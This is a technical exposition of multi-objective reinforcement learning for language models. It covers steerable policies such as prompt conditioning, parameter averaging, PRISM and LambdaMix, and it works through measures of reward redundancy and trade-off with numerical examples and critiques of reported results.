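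The obvious solution is to train one model per weighting, but the number of models grows quickly with the number of reward components. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weightings of two components, 66 of three and 1,001 of five. Researchers have developed three approaches that need less compute.

### Telling the model the weighting

A conditioned policy $\pi(y \mid x, w)$ takes the weighting as a second input. Training repeats four steps:

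1. Draw a weighting $w$ from a chosen distribution $p$.
2. Give the model the prompt and $w$, and sample answers.
3. Score each answer by $w^\top r$.
4. Make the higher-scoring answers more likely when the model receives that $w$.

The objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, w)}\big[w^\top r(x, y)\big]$$

Unlike hidden random weights, these don't average out to a fixed weighting, because the model can write a different answer for each one.

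The simplest way to supply the weighting is as text. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) begin each prompt with percentages, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Conditional Language Policy (CLP), from Wang and colleagues (2024), instead supplies the weighting mainly through the model's parameters. According to Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, CLP keeps some separate parameters for each reward, combines them according to the weighting, and draws new weightings during training. Wang and colleagues also found that adding the weighting to the prompt could make the model easier to steer.

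### Averaging parameters

Rewarded Soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one training run per reward. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each reward and then averages the copies' parameters using the user's weighting:

$$\theta(w) = \sum_j w_j \theta_j$$

If a parameter is 2.0 in the copy trained for detail and 3.0 in the copy trained for readability, it becomes 2.2 in the doctor's model. The copies must have the same architecture and starting point.

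The method assumes that a model halfway between two good models is also good. Training never tests this because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the intermediate trade-offs come from a combination rule, not from optimisation. The averaged model can do better or worse than picking one of the copies at random for each request. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues also found that copies trained on one reward did poorly on the other, which hurt the trade-offs between the two rewards. If each user has a different weighting, merging parameters for every request also takes a lot of computation.

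### PRISM: combining policies

A third approach combines the models' predictions for the next token. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) combines models that were trained separately. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), Liang, Zhong and colleagues present PRISM, a method that trains the parts together. They argue that adding conflicting rewards before the update produces a compromise that does poorly on every reward.

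PRISM has a positive policy for each reward and one negative policy that represents bad answers of every kind. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k R_k\Big] - \frac{1}{\eta} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\psi], \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight on reward $R_k$, $\mu$ is the current model, $\eta$ controls how far the new policy may move from it, and the penalty $\psi$ is large when any one reward is low. The best policy is proportional to $\mu \exp(\eta[\sum_k \alpha_k R_k - \gamma\psi])$. Because the $\alpha_k$ minus $\gamma$ equal one, this splits into separate factors:

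$$\pi^* \propto \frac{\prod_k (\pi_k^+)^{\alpha_k}}{(\pi^-)^{\gamma}}, \qquad \pi_k^+ \propto \mu\, e^{\eta R_k}, \qquad \pi^- \propto \mu\, e^{\eta \psi}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so PRISM adds the policies' logits (the scores a model gives each possible next token) with weights $\alpha_k$ and subtracts $\gamma$ times the negative policy's logits. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the first token's logit is higher than the second's by 2 under the correctness policy, lower by 1 under the format policy, and lower by 2 under the negative policy. With weights of 0.7 on correctness and 0.35 on format, and $\gamma = 0.05$, the combined difference is 1.4 − 0.35 + 0.1 = 1.15, which gives the first token a probability of 76%. Swapping the correctness and format weights lowers that probability to 52%.

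If $\gamma$ is zero, the objective is a weighted sum of rewards with the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. In theory, mixing policies in this way then has the same optimum as mixing rewards, so any advantage must come from the penalty $\psi$, from easier training, or from the freedom to change the weights later. In principle, $\psi$ can change which answer is best. For example, suppose three answers have rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49), with $\alpha_k = 0.525$, $\gamma = 0.05$, and $\psi$ equal to one minus the lower reward. The first two answers each score 0.475, and the third scores highest at 0.489, although no weighted sum of the rewards would choose it.

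The formula also suggests that one can train the positive policies without knowing the weights. This is exactly true only for the first round of training, because in later rounds the training answers come from the combined policy, which depends on the weights. Combining logits token by token also only approximates multiplying the probabilities of whole answers.

All the policies share one language model and differ only in a short trainable prefix. The negative policy's updates change only its own prefix. With three rewards, the four branches run in one batch, which raised the time per response from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds. Computation still grows with the number of branches.

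Liang and colleagues trained three small models on science questions, using one reward for a correct answer and another for correct format. The table compares PRISM with GDPO on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Format: GDPO | Format: PRISM | Accuracy: GDPO | Accuracy: PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 26.34% | 81.25% | 28.35% | 33.04% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.56% | 87.95% | 29.01% | 29.24% |
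| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.94% | 88.17% | 29.91% | 31.92% |

Most of the gain is in format. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy differs by a single question. Liang and colleagues report that PRISM's overall score for this model, which covers both GPQA and the easier ScienceQA, is 8.04 points above the best baseline. However, they give its GPQA average as 58.45, while the three figures it should summarise average 47.62. Averaging the three figures, as in every other row, reduces the overall gain to about 2.6 points. The overall gains for the other two models are 17.8 and 0.6 points.

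In tool calling, PRISM scored 53.5% on the benchmark's own accuracy measure, compared with 52.1% for GDPO. The two scored about the same on a stricter measure. On Alpaca, PRISM's helpfulness and harmlessness scores averaged 3.41, compared with 3.26 for the best baseline. The tables have no error bars.

These comparisons each concern one trade-off, so they provide little evidence about serving many users. Liang and colleagues addressed this by testing three settings on tool calling, each with a weight of 0.55 on one reward and 0.25 on the other two. Correctness, format and reasoning length were each highest in the setting that gave them the most weight. In one example, a user asked to buy cinema tickets. The model bought them under the correctness-heavy setting but only looked up show times under the other two.

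### Trade-off curves and hypervolume

Researchers usually evaluate a steerable model by running it under a series of weightings, averaging each reward over the test prompts, and plotting the results. A common summary is *hypervolume*, the volume (or area, with two rewards) of reward space that the results dominate, measured from a fixed reference point.

If the competing answers X, Y and Z are treated as the average results of three settings, with (0, 0) as the reference point, then X = (1.0, 0.2) dominates a rectangle with an area of 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20. Y = (0.7, 0.7) adds the part of its rectangle that lies above X's, which is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Z = (0.2, 1.0) adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The hypervolume is the sum of these areas, 0.61.

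Adding two settings that score (0.9, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.9) raises the hypervolume to 0.71 but benefits neither the doctor nor the patient. Under either one's weighting, the new points score at most 0.81, less than the 0.84 each already had. A denser front helps only the users whose best option is among the new points, such as a user with the weighting (0.65, 0.35), who goes from 0.72 to about 0.74.

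Hypervolume can even be higher for a model that can't be steered than for one that can. A model that always scores (0.8, 0.8) has a hypervolume of 0.64, more than the 0.61 of X, Y and Z together, yet it gives the doctor and the patient only 0.80 each. The comparison also depends on the reference point. Measured from (−1, −1), the three settings have the larger hypervolume, 3.61 against 3.24.

Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether users who put more weight on a reward get a higher score on it. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) therefore reports two more measures. *Span* is the difference between the highest and lowest average score on a reward across the weightings. A *reversal* is a step at which a reward's weight goes up but its average score goes down.

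### A failed run on Maze

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested whether conditioning could replace VPO on their Maze task, where gold and diamonds compete. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 1,000 mazes, giving each maze one random weighting and listing the weights at the end of the prompt.

After training, the conditioned model scored 0.205 under equal weights, whether the prompt contained those weights or random ones. Its best of six attempts was no better than its best of three. VPO scored 0.512 with three attempts and 0.576 with six. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues conclude that the conditioned model had collapsed to one behaviour and no longer responded to the weighting.

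The model had also become bad at mazes. Before training, its best of three attempts averaged 0.341. A route that reaches the exit and avoids all lava scores at least 0.5, even without treasure, so unless the model often crossed lava, it must have failed to reach the exit in more than half of the mazes. GRPO with random weights hidden from the model scored 0.414, and the conditioned run differed only in showing the weights in the prompt. With one run of each, it is unclear whether showing the weights caused the drop or training went wrong for some other reason. Training also lasted only about two dozen batches.

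A conditioned model trained on UltraFeedback did not collapse in this way. It scored 0.727 with one attempt and 0.767 with fifty, slightly below ordinary GRPO's 0.741 and 0.779. The UltraFeedback rewards are nearly collinear, so conditioning could not help much.

### When conditioning works

Conditioning through the prompt has worked on other tasks. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues had a model write two answers under a random weighting, then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher weighted sum of rewards. They used two pairs of rewards that tend to conflict: helpfulness and harmlessness in conversation, and overall quality and factual consistency in summaries. The results moved steadily along the trade-off curve as the weights changed. The curve dominated those of Rewarded Soups and of prompt conditioning with ordinary reinforcement learning.

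Success depended on the weightings used in training. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues drew them from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter favours extreme weightings when it is below 1 and nearly equal weights when it is above 1. In conversation, a low concentration produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. In summarisation, a high concentration made the results cluster around one point. Lee and colleagues found that the concentration that worked also depended on the pair of rewards. A concentration of 5 worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the curve for humour and helpfulness, and lowering it to 0.5 restored that curve. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used a concentration of 1 in the Maze run and report no other setting.

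Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, shifts the distribution of weightings during training towards those with the lowest weighted reward. They report that it gives the best trade-off curve on most of their tasks, with less than half the training time of the fastest baseline. But a low reward doesn't always mean that the model has more to learn, since the highest achievable reward may be lower for some weightings.

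Steering a model through its parameters can have a much larger effect than a line in the prompt. LambdaMix, the method of Karouzos and Aletras, trains one adapter (a small set of added parameters) per reward. The weighting determines how the adapters are mixed when the model writes an answer and how much each standardised reward counts in the update. The table shows results for helpfulness and harmlessness with Qwen3.5-9B at 11 weightings.

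| Measure | Prompt conditioning | LambdaMix |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.776 | 0.874 |
| Span, helpfulness | 0.300 | 1.931 |
| Span, harmlessness | 0.379 | 1.982 |
| Reversals, both rewards | 5 | 1 |
| Settings not dominated by another | 5 | 10 |

Karouzos and Aletras also reimplemented PRISM. On this model, changing the weighting affected PRISM's scores less than it affected those of prompt conditioning. PRISM had a lower hypervolume than LambdaMix on all four models they tested. On one of the four, Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes requests between separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

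Part of LambdaMix's advantage comes from differences in how the models trained, not from serving different users. At equal weights on Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, while a model trained with GDPO for exactly those weights scored 5.04 and 7.75. In principle, a model trained for a single weighting should do at least as well at that weighting as one trained for many, so the ability to serve many weightings can't explain this gain.

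## How to measure redundancy among rewards

Methods that keep the reward vector can help only when the answer that scores highest on one reward is not the best on another. Developers can check this with little extra computation, because training already scores every rollout on every reward. The usual summary of those scores, an average correlation, can miss real conflicts or indicate false ones.

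### The mean off-diagonal correlation

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues compute the average in four steps:

1. Sample answers from the model and stack their reward vectors into one matrix, with a row for each answer and a column for each component. Answers to all prompts go into the same matrix.
2. Drop any component that has the same value in every row.
3. Compute the Pearson correlation between every pair of remaining columns.
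4. Average the correlations between different components.

With $d$ remaining components, the result is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{d(d-1)}\sum_{j \neq k}\rho_{jk}$$

For their Maze task the matrix had 3,000 rows, from 30 answers to each of 100 mazes.

The four word-count programs make a small example. Add a format score that equals 1 for all four programs. Its standard deviation is zero, so its correlations are undefined and step 2 removes it. The other three components give this matrix:

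| | Correctness | Speed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| Speed | 0.16 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Length | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |

The mean off-diagonal correlation is (0.16 + 0.25 − 0.50)/3, or about −0.03. A developer who looked only at this average would miss the negative correlation between correctness and length.

Dropping constant rewards also complicates comparisons over time. A format reward disappears from the matrix once the model always formats its answers correctly, so the averages at two checkpoints may cover different sets of rewards. For CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues keep a constant reward in the matrix and set its row and column to zero. That works for their denominator, but it would distort an average. If two rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and a third never varies, the average correlation would be 0.3.

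### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Computing the correlation between two rewards across all prompts mixes differences between answers with differences between prompts. For example, suppose the two answers to an easy prompt score (0.9, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.9), and the two answers to a hard prompt score (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3). The correlation is −1 within each prompt, but the pooled correlation is 0.8 because both rewards are higher on the easy prompt.

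The pooled covariance is the average covariance within prompts plus the covariance of the prompts' mean scores. Here the two parts are −0.01 and 0.09, for a total of 0.08. GRPO subtracts each prompt's mean before it compares answers, so the second part has no effect on training, even though it makes the pooled covariance positive.

Pooling answers across prompts can also make two rewards appear to conflict when they agree within each prompt. If one prompt's answers score (0.8, 0.1) and (1.0, 0.3), and another's score (0.0, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9), the pooled correlation is −0.84. But on each prompt the second answer is better on both rewards, so choosing it involves no trade-off.

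Some reward definitions produce this effect by themselves. In the MuSiQue experiments, a question can need up to four supporting paragraphs, and each has its own 0/1 reward. On questions that need only two, the model automatically earns the third and fourth rewards. If half the questions are of this kind, and on the rest the model earns the third and fourth rewards independently half the time, the pooled correlation between these two rewards is 0.33, entirely because the two types of question are mixed.

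The remedy is to subtract each prompt's mean from every reward before computing the correlations:

$$\tilde r_{j}(x, y) = r_j(x, y) - \text{mean}_{y'}\, r_j(x, y')$$

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) centres rewards in this way. It combines models already trained on other rewards to predict the model that reinforcement learning would produce for a new reward. Centring removes any bonus that depends only on the prompt, because such a bonus doesn't change which policy is optimal.

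They also measured how much this matters when estimating the weights for combining the models. For models trained with GRPO, 25 prompts with four centred answers each gave weights with a cosine of 0.74 to those from the full dataset, where 1 means the same direction. Using 320 prompts with one answer each gave only 0.38, despite the larger number of answers, because a single answer can't be centred. For models trained on fixed pairs of answers, the cosines were closer, at 0.85 with four answers per prompt and 0.80 with one.

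Pooling the centred scores is more reliable than averaging a separate correlation for each prompt, because with two answers per prompt, every defined correlation is exactly 1 or −1. However, pooling gives more influence to prompts on which scores vary widely. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation within the prompt removes that difference, and is the right choice for GDPO, which does the same before adding rewards. Olaleye and colleagues note that within-group correlation is the relevant one for GDPO, but they logged only correlations over the whole batch, which their own method uses.

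### What the average hides

Positive and negative correlations can still cancel after centring. If three rewards have pairwise correlations of 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, the mean correlation is zero, even though the first two rewards are nearly duplicates and both conflict with the third. Bai and colleagues avoid this by averaging absolute correlations, which gives 0.53 here. However, their average can't distinguish duplicate rewards from opposite ones, because it counts correlations of 1 and −1 the same.

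The average also can't become very negative when there are many rewards. The sum of $d$ standardised rewards has a variance of $d + d(d-1)\bar\rho$. Since a variance is never negative,

$$\bar\rho \geq -\frac{1}{d-1}$$

With five rewards, the lowest possible mean is −0.25. In the LiveCodeBench experiments, each test case is a component, and training uses up to 32 of them. On a problem with 32 test cases, the mean can't fall below about −0.03, even if some tests conflict sharply.

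A mean near zero can therefore occur when rewards compete strongly or when they don't compete at all, as with independent format and correctness rewards. The full matrix is small enough to print, and it is better to read it before its average.

### Binary, nested and gated rewards

Many rewards are either 0 or 1, and their success rates limit the correlations they can have. Let two such rewards have success rates $p$ and $q$, with $p \leq q$. They can't both succeed more often than the harder one does, so their covariance is at most $p - pq$. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

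$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)}}$$

Nested rewards reach this limit. In the coding rewards of Hu and colleagues, a program must have valid syntax to compile, compile to run, and run to pass the tests. After GRPO, 85.5% of their 7B model's programs ran without errors on the test problems, and 15.8% passed all tests. If every passing program also ran without errors, the correlation between the two results is 0.18. After CorrGRPO, the rates were 80.7% and 24.1%, which gives a correlation of 0.28, and the difference comes only from the change in success rates. Neither correlation is evidence of a trade-off, because a program that passes all tests earns both rewards.

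The correlation also has a lower limit. If a model's answers earn each of two pass/fail rewards 95% of the time, the correlation between the rewards can't fall below about −0.05, even if no answer misses both. This limit approaches zero as the model earns both rewards more often, so any remaining conflict becomes harder to detect from the correlation.

A gate that sets several rewards to zero together can also hide conflict between them. In Maze, a route that misses the exit scores zero on every reward. If half the routes miss the exit, a quarter collect all the gold and no diamonds, and a quarter collect all the diamonds and no gold, then the gold and diamond rewards have a correlation of −1 among the successful routes but only −0.33 among all routes.

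Measuring correlation only among good answers introduces a bias of its own. Suppose the vectors (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common, so their components are independent. Discarding (0, 0) as a bad answer leaves a correlation of −0.5, even though (1, 1) remains and is best on both rewards. It is safer to separate failures that a gate produces, such as unreadable answers, than to select answers by their total score.

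### Changes during training and sampling error

The correlation between rewards depends on which model wrote the answers. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues measured it after training and warn that it describes the trained models' outputs and is not a prediction made beforehand. On one of their tasks, the same rewards had a mean correlation of 0.62 after GRPO and 0.86 after VPO. A single measurement can also go out of date quickly. In the mathematics runs with WAS-PO, the correlation fell from about 0.98 to 0.41 within 50 steps.

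Correlations between rewards are noisy when estimated from few answers. For normally distributed rewards, Olaleye and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as about $(1-\rho^2)^2/N$ for $N$ independent answers. Their batches had 32 answers, which implies a standard error of 0.18 when the true correlation is zero. Answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so 32 answers in groups of four could carry as little information as eight independent ones, which would raise the standard error to 0.35. For skewed 0/1 rewards, the variance can be several times larger still. Error bars should therefore come from resampling whole prompts with all their answers.

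### Counting independent directions

The *effective number of rewards* summarises the whole correlation matrix without letting signs cancel. It uses the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which are the variances of the standardised rewards along uncorrelated directions. For two rewards with correlation $\rho$, these are the variances $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$ of the scaled sum and difference. For $d$ rewards the eigenvalues always add up to $d$, and the effective number is

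$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{d^2}{\sum_{j,k}\rho_{jk}^2}$$

If every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, the sum of squares is $d + d(d-1)\rho^2$, so the formula simplifies to

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{d}{1 + (d-1)\rho^2}$$

The effective number of rewards is $d$ when all $d$ rewards are independent and 1 when they are exact copies. Three rewards with pairwise correlations of 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4 have an effective number of 1.83, even though their mean correlation is zero.

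*Effective rank* uses the same eigenvalues but measures their spread by entropy. With $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_k \lambda_k$ as the share of variance along direction $i$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

The table compares the two for five rewards with equal correlations.

| Correlation of every pair | Effective number | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 3.41 |
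| 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.94 |
| 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.25 |

Effective rank is always equal to or higher than the other measure, because it gives more weight to directions with little variance. Results are comparable only if they use the same formula. Both formulas also have a serious flaw, which is that two rewards with a correlation of −1 score 1, the same as two copies of one reward, even though no pair of rewards conflicts more. A low value therefore indicates redundancy only if the strong correlations are positive.

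Hamidieh and colleagues used effective rank to compare rewards with what models learn from them. They trained 20 copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model with GRPO, each on one automatically computed reward, such as readability or noun density. They then had the original model write 2,400 answers, four to each of 600 prompts, and recorded each answer's 20 rewards and 20 log-ratios. The log-ratios measure how much more likely each trained copy is than the original to write that answer. After centring within prompts, the log-ratios had about half the effective rank of the rewards.

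For ten models trained with public reward models, the gap in rank between the log-ratios and the rewards was smaller when the trained models wrote the answers, at 6.09 for the log-ratios and 8.00 for the rewards. In another set of four reward models, the log-ratios had the lower rank only when the original model wrote the answers.

Rewards that give different scores can therefore still teach overlapping behaviour. When they do, the effective number of rewards overstates how many distinct policies a developer could train. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that the starting model may have only a few directions that are easy to amplify, or that the same behaviours may be useful for different rewards. The 20 GRPO runs lasted only 28 steps each, so longer training might separate the models further.

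### The variance that other rewards explain

Pairwise correlations and the effective number are both poor at detecting a reward that duplicates a combination of others. Consider three independent rewards with equal variance and a fourth that is their average. The fourth adds no information, but its correlation with each of the others is only 0.58, the mean off-diagonal correlation is 0.29, and the effective number is 2.67.

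Regressing each reward on the rest finds this directly. The share of reward $j$'s variance that the other rewards explain is

$$R_j^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix. In the example, $\Sigma$ has no inverse, because the other three rewards determine each one exactly, so all four shares are 1. That means a developer can drop any one of the four, but has to recompute the shares before dropping another.

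With many rewards and few answers, a regression can fit noise. It is better to fit the coefficients on some prompts and compute the share on others:

$$R_j^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\tilde r_j - \hat r_j)^2}{\sum \tilde r_j^2}$$

where $\hat r_j$ is the prediction and the sums run over the held-out answers. Hamidieh and colleagues did this for their ten reward models. The other nine rewards explained a median of 50% of the within-prompt variation in the one left out. By contrast, the other nine models' log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variation in the left-out model's log-ratio, which again suggests that the trained models overlapped more than their rewards did.

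They also regress a new reward on existing models' log-ratios and call the share of variance explained on held-out data *coverage*. Coverage helped identify which new rewards their method could handle. Count a prediction as failed if it recovered less than half of the reward gain from actual training and was no closer to the trained model than the starting model was. Then 3 of 23 predictions failed for rewards they classed as covered, compared with 15 of 27 for the rest. But their usual cut-off of 0.3 did not work for every set of models. In one set, coverage was near zero and the method still recovered more than half of the gain.

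A reward with a high explained share is not always safe to remove. A reward that is the exact opposite of another can be predicted perfectly from it, so the signs of the coefficients matter. When the other rewards explain 95% of a reward, the remaining 5% may separate the best answers from one another.

### Changes of winner under random weightings

The measures so far describe how scores vary. A more direct test of a trade-off is whether different weightings choose different answers:

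1. Draw many weightings at random, for example uniformly over all lists of non-negative weights that sum to one.
2. For each prompt, find the sampled answer with the highest weighted sum under each weighting. Treat answers with identical reward vectors as one.
3. Let $q_y$ be the share of weightings under which answer $y$ wins.
4. Compute the probability that two random weightings choose different winners, and average it over prompts:

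$$C = 1 - \sum_y q_y^2$$

In the drug example, the three answers X, Y and Z scored (1.0, 0.2), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.2, 1.0) for detail and readability. X and Z each win 37.5% of weightings and Y wins 25%, so $C$ is 0.66. When the rewards are collinear, X always wins and $C$ is 0.

$C$ does not measure how much the choice matters. Two answers that score (0.81, 0.80) and (0.80, 0.81) give $C = 0.5$, though no user would notice the difference. The value of knowing the weighting does measure this. It is the gain from choosing the best answer for each weighting instead of one answer for all. If weightings are uniformly distributed, it is 0.1125 for X, Y and Z but 0.0025 for the two near-identical answers. A developer should report both $C$ and the value of knowing the weighting.

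These calculations need no new model outputs or reward scores. VPO performs similar ones during training, and Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found that going from 1 to 100 weightings added about 0.012 seconds to a step of roughly 117 seconds. The results of the calculations depend on the rewards' scales and on which weightings the developer draws. If deployment will use weights close to $w^*$, weightings that put almost all the weight on one component exaggerate the trade-off.

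The number of different winners estimates the number of supported answers, though random draws can miss an answer that wins only in a very narrow range of weightings. For an exact test of answer $y$, one can solve a linear programme that looks for non-negative weights, summing to one, under which $y$ beats every other answer by the largest possible margin:

$$\max_{w,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) \geq t \;\text{ for all } y' \neq y$$

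The answer is supported if the largest margin $t$ is positive. If only one sampled answer is supported, it is best for every weighting. If four are supported, those four include a best answer for every weighting. The coding rewards that form a chain, from valid syntax to passing all tests, always give exactly one supported answer, whatever their correlations.

The count leaves out balanced answers that no weighted sum selects, such as one that scores (0.49, 0.49) when the others score (1, 0) and (0, 1). A developer with nonlinear preferences should count Pareto-optimal answers as well, which gives three here instead of two.

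Average distance between reward vectors, which Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use to measure diversity, cannot replace either count because it does not show whether the vectors trade one reward against another. The vectors (0, 0) and (1, 1) are as far apart as (1, 0) and (0, 1) when distance is the sum of the absolute differences on each component, but only the second pair involves a trade-off.

### The cosine between gradients

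Training changes parameters, so one can also ask whether an update that raises one reward would raise or lower another. Let $g_j = \nabla J_j$ be the gradient of the expected value of reward $j$. The cosine between two gradients is

$$\cos(g_j, g_k) = \frac{g_j^\top g_k}{\lVert g_j \rVert\,\lVert g_k \rVert}$$

If it is negative, a small step along one gradient lowers the other reward.

In a very simple case, the cosine between the gradients for two rewards equals the rewards' within-prompt correlation. Suppose a model answers a single prompt and has one adjustable logit for each answer. The gradient of $J_j$ with respect to the logit of answer $y$ is $\pi(y)(r_j(y) - J_j)$. If all the answers are equally likely, the full gradient is the list of reward $j$'s deviations from its mean, multiplied by a constant. The cosine between two such lists is the Pearson correlation between the two rewards.

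Real models share parameters across answers and prompts, so gradient cosines can differ from reward correlations. Gradient cosines are most useful for rewards that never grade the same answer, such as RDPO's correctness reward for mathematics and its rubric score for writing. Their correlation can't be computed, but updates for one task could still harm the other.

A cosine near zero is hard to interpret because noise in gradient estimates tends to push the cosine towards zero. If noise makes up half the squared length of each estimate, two identical true gradients will have an estimated cosine of about 0.5. Splitting the data in half and comparing the two estimates for the same reward shows how high the cosine could be in practice.

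Updates can also be nearly perpendicular in parameter space and still change behaviour in similar ways. In Hamidieh and colleagues' 20 trained models, the total weight changes were almost perpendicular, but the log-ratios overlapped. Training time is another reason to use gradient cosines sparingly. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, a method that compared gradients at every step more than doubled it.

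### Which rewards can be dropped?

Researchers in evolutionary optimisation studied redundant objectives long before the problem became common in language-model training. In "Are All Objectives Necessary?" (2006), Brockhoff and Zitzler call a set of objectives redundant if a smaller subset gives the same Pareto dominance relation among all available solutions. They propose exact and heuristic algorithms for finding a smallest such subset.

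The table shows how dropping each reward would change dominance among the four word-count programs.

| Reward dropped | Dominance among the remaining rewards |
|---|---|
| None | A, B and C each dominate D |
| Speed | Unchanged |
| Length | B now also dominates C |
| Correctness | B and C now also dominate A, and A ties with D |

Speed is redundant by this test because the separate information it contains does not change which programs dominate others. Correlation suggests that speed is not redundant, since the other two rewards correlate only weakly with it and explain just 17% of its variance among these programs.

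Removing a reward can still change which program a developer would choose. Under the weighting (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), B scores 0.76 and A scores 0.72. Dropping speed and rescaling the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25 puts A ahead, 0.80 to 0.70. The dominance test therefore suits someone who will inspect the whole Pareto front. For a developer who uses a fixed weighted sum, a reward matters if removing it changes the advantages, even when dominance stays the same.

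The dominance test is also strict. If two near-identical rewards rank even one pair of answers differently, both are necessary, so noisy learned scores will rarely count as redundant. Ignoring small differences, such as those below 0.02, makes the test more practical. Seven rewards have only 127 non-empty subsets to check, but 32 test cases have more than four billion, so heuristics become necessary.

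### An order of use

Measuring redundancy first requires a complete log. For every answer, the developer should store the prompt, the training step, whether the answer was readable, and each reward before weighting or standardisation. If a reward counts only when another is high enough, the log should also include its value before that condition is applied.

The answers should be sampled from the model being trained, at the training temperature, and the prompts should stay the same at every stage. Hamidieh and colleagues found that about 100 prompts with four answers each gave nearly the same combination weights as their full set, with cosine similarities of 0.94 and 0.97. That is a reasonable minimum for correlations too, though nobody has tested it for them. Counting winners requires more answers per prompt, because a sample of four will often miss the extremes. Useful times to measure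 are before training, several times in the first 50 steps, then at regular checkpoints, and at the end.

From that log, the developer can proceed as follows:

1. Record how often each reward varies within a prompt. A reward that is constant on most prompts has little influence on GRPO there, whatever its correlations elsewhere.
2. Print the within-prompt correlation matrix, with the pooled matrix beside it. A large difference between them comes from the mix of prompts.
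3. Compute the explained share for every reward, and inspect those above about 0.9 as candidates for merging.
4. Compute the winner changes, the value of knowing the weighting, and the number of supported answers.
5. Measure gradient cosines only if a reward falls during training for no obvious reason, or if different tasks have different rewards.

| Question | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
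| Do two rewards rise and fall together? | Within-prompt correlation | Bad answers can hide competition between good ones |
| How many separate directions do the scores span? | Effective number or effective rank | Opposites look like copies |
| Do the other rewards already contain this one? | Explained share, on held-out prompts | Finds only linear relationships |
| Would different weights choose different answers? | Winner changes and supported answers | Tiny differences count fully |
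| How much would a different choice be worth? | Value of knowing the weighting | Depends on reward scales and on the weightings drawn |
| Does training on one reward harm another now? | Gradient cosine | Noisy and expensive |
| Can a reward go without changing the Pareto front? | Dominance test | One reversed pair is enough to fail it |

The 0.9 threshold in step 3 is a rule of thumb for deciding what to inspect. So far, no experiment supports a universal threshold for any of these measures.

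Measurements taken before and after training can lead to different conclusions about whether trade-offs exist. On MuSiQue, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found an average of 4.04 distinct reward vectors among the untrained model's 30 answers to a question, and 1.33 after GRPO. Since supported answers must have distinct reward vectors, the GRPO-trained model can have an average of at most 1.33 supported answers per question. A low count could mean that one answer is best under every weighting, or that the model has stopped writing the alternatives. Scoring both models' answers together for the same prompts helps to distinguish these cases. If some of the untrained model's answers score best under some weightings, then a trade-off exists under these rewards, but the trained model no longer produces the answers that show it.

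## Where the gains come from, and whether correlation predicts them

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report that VPO beats GRPO when a system can choose the best of many samples, and that it helps most when the reward components disagree about which answer is best. Their data provide only weak evidence that the reward vector itself produces the gain, or that a low correlation between rewards predicts where the gain will occur. Methods that train for search with a single score achieve most of the same gain, and five very different tasks are too few to establish a link with correlation.

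In these experiments, the model writes three answers in one output. VPO takes the best answer's score under each of 100 random weightings and uses the average of those scores as the reward.

### The five tasks

| Task | Reward components | Deployment weighting $w^*$ | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (find a route) | Reaching the exit, gold, diamonds, avoiding lava | Equal | 100 mazes |
| MuSiQue (cite paragraphs and answer a question) | Four citations, F1 of the answer | 1/7 per citation, 3/7 for F1 | 300 questions |
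| EUREQA (identify five hidden names in a chain) | One per name | Equal | 682 questions |
| ToolRL (call software functions) | Format, tool name, argument names, argument values | Equal | 80 prompts |
| UltraFeedback (answer general prompts) | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | Overall score only | 200 prompts |

The models are versions of Qwen3 with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

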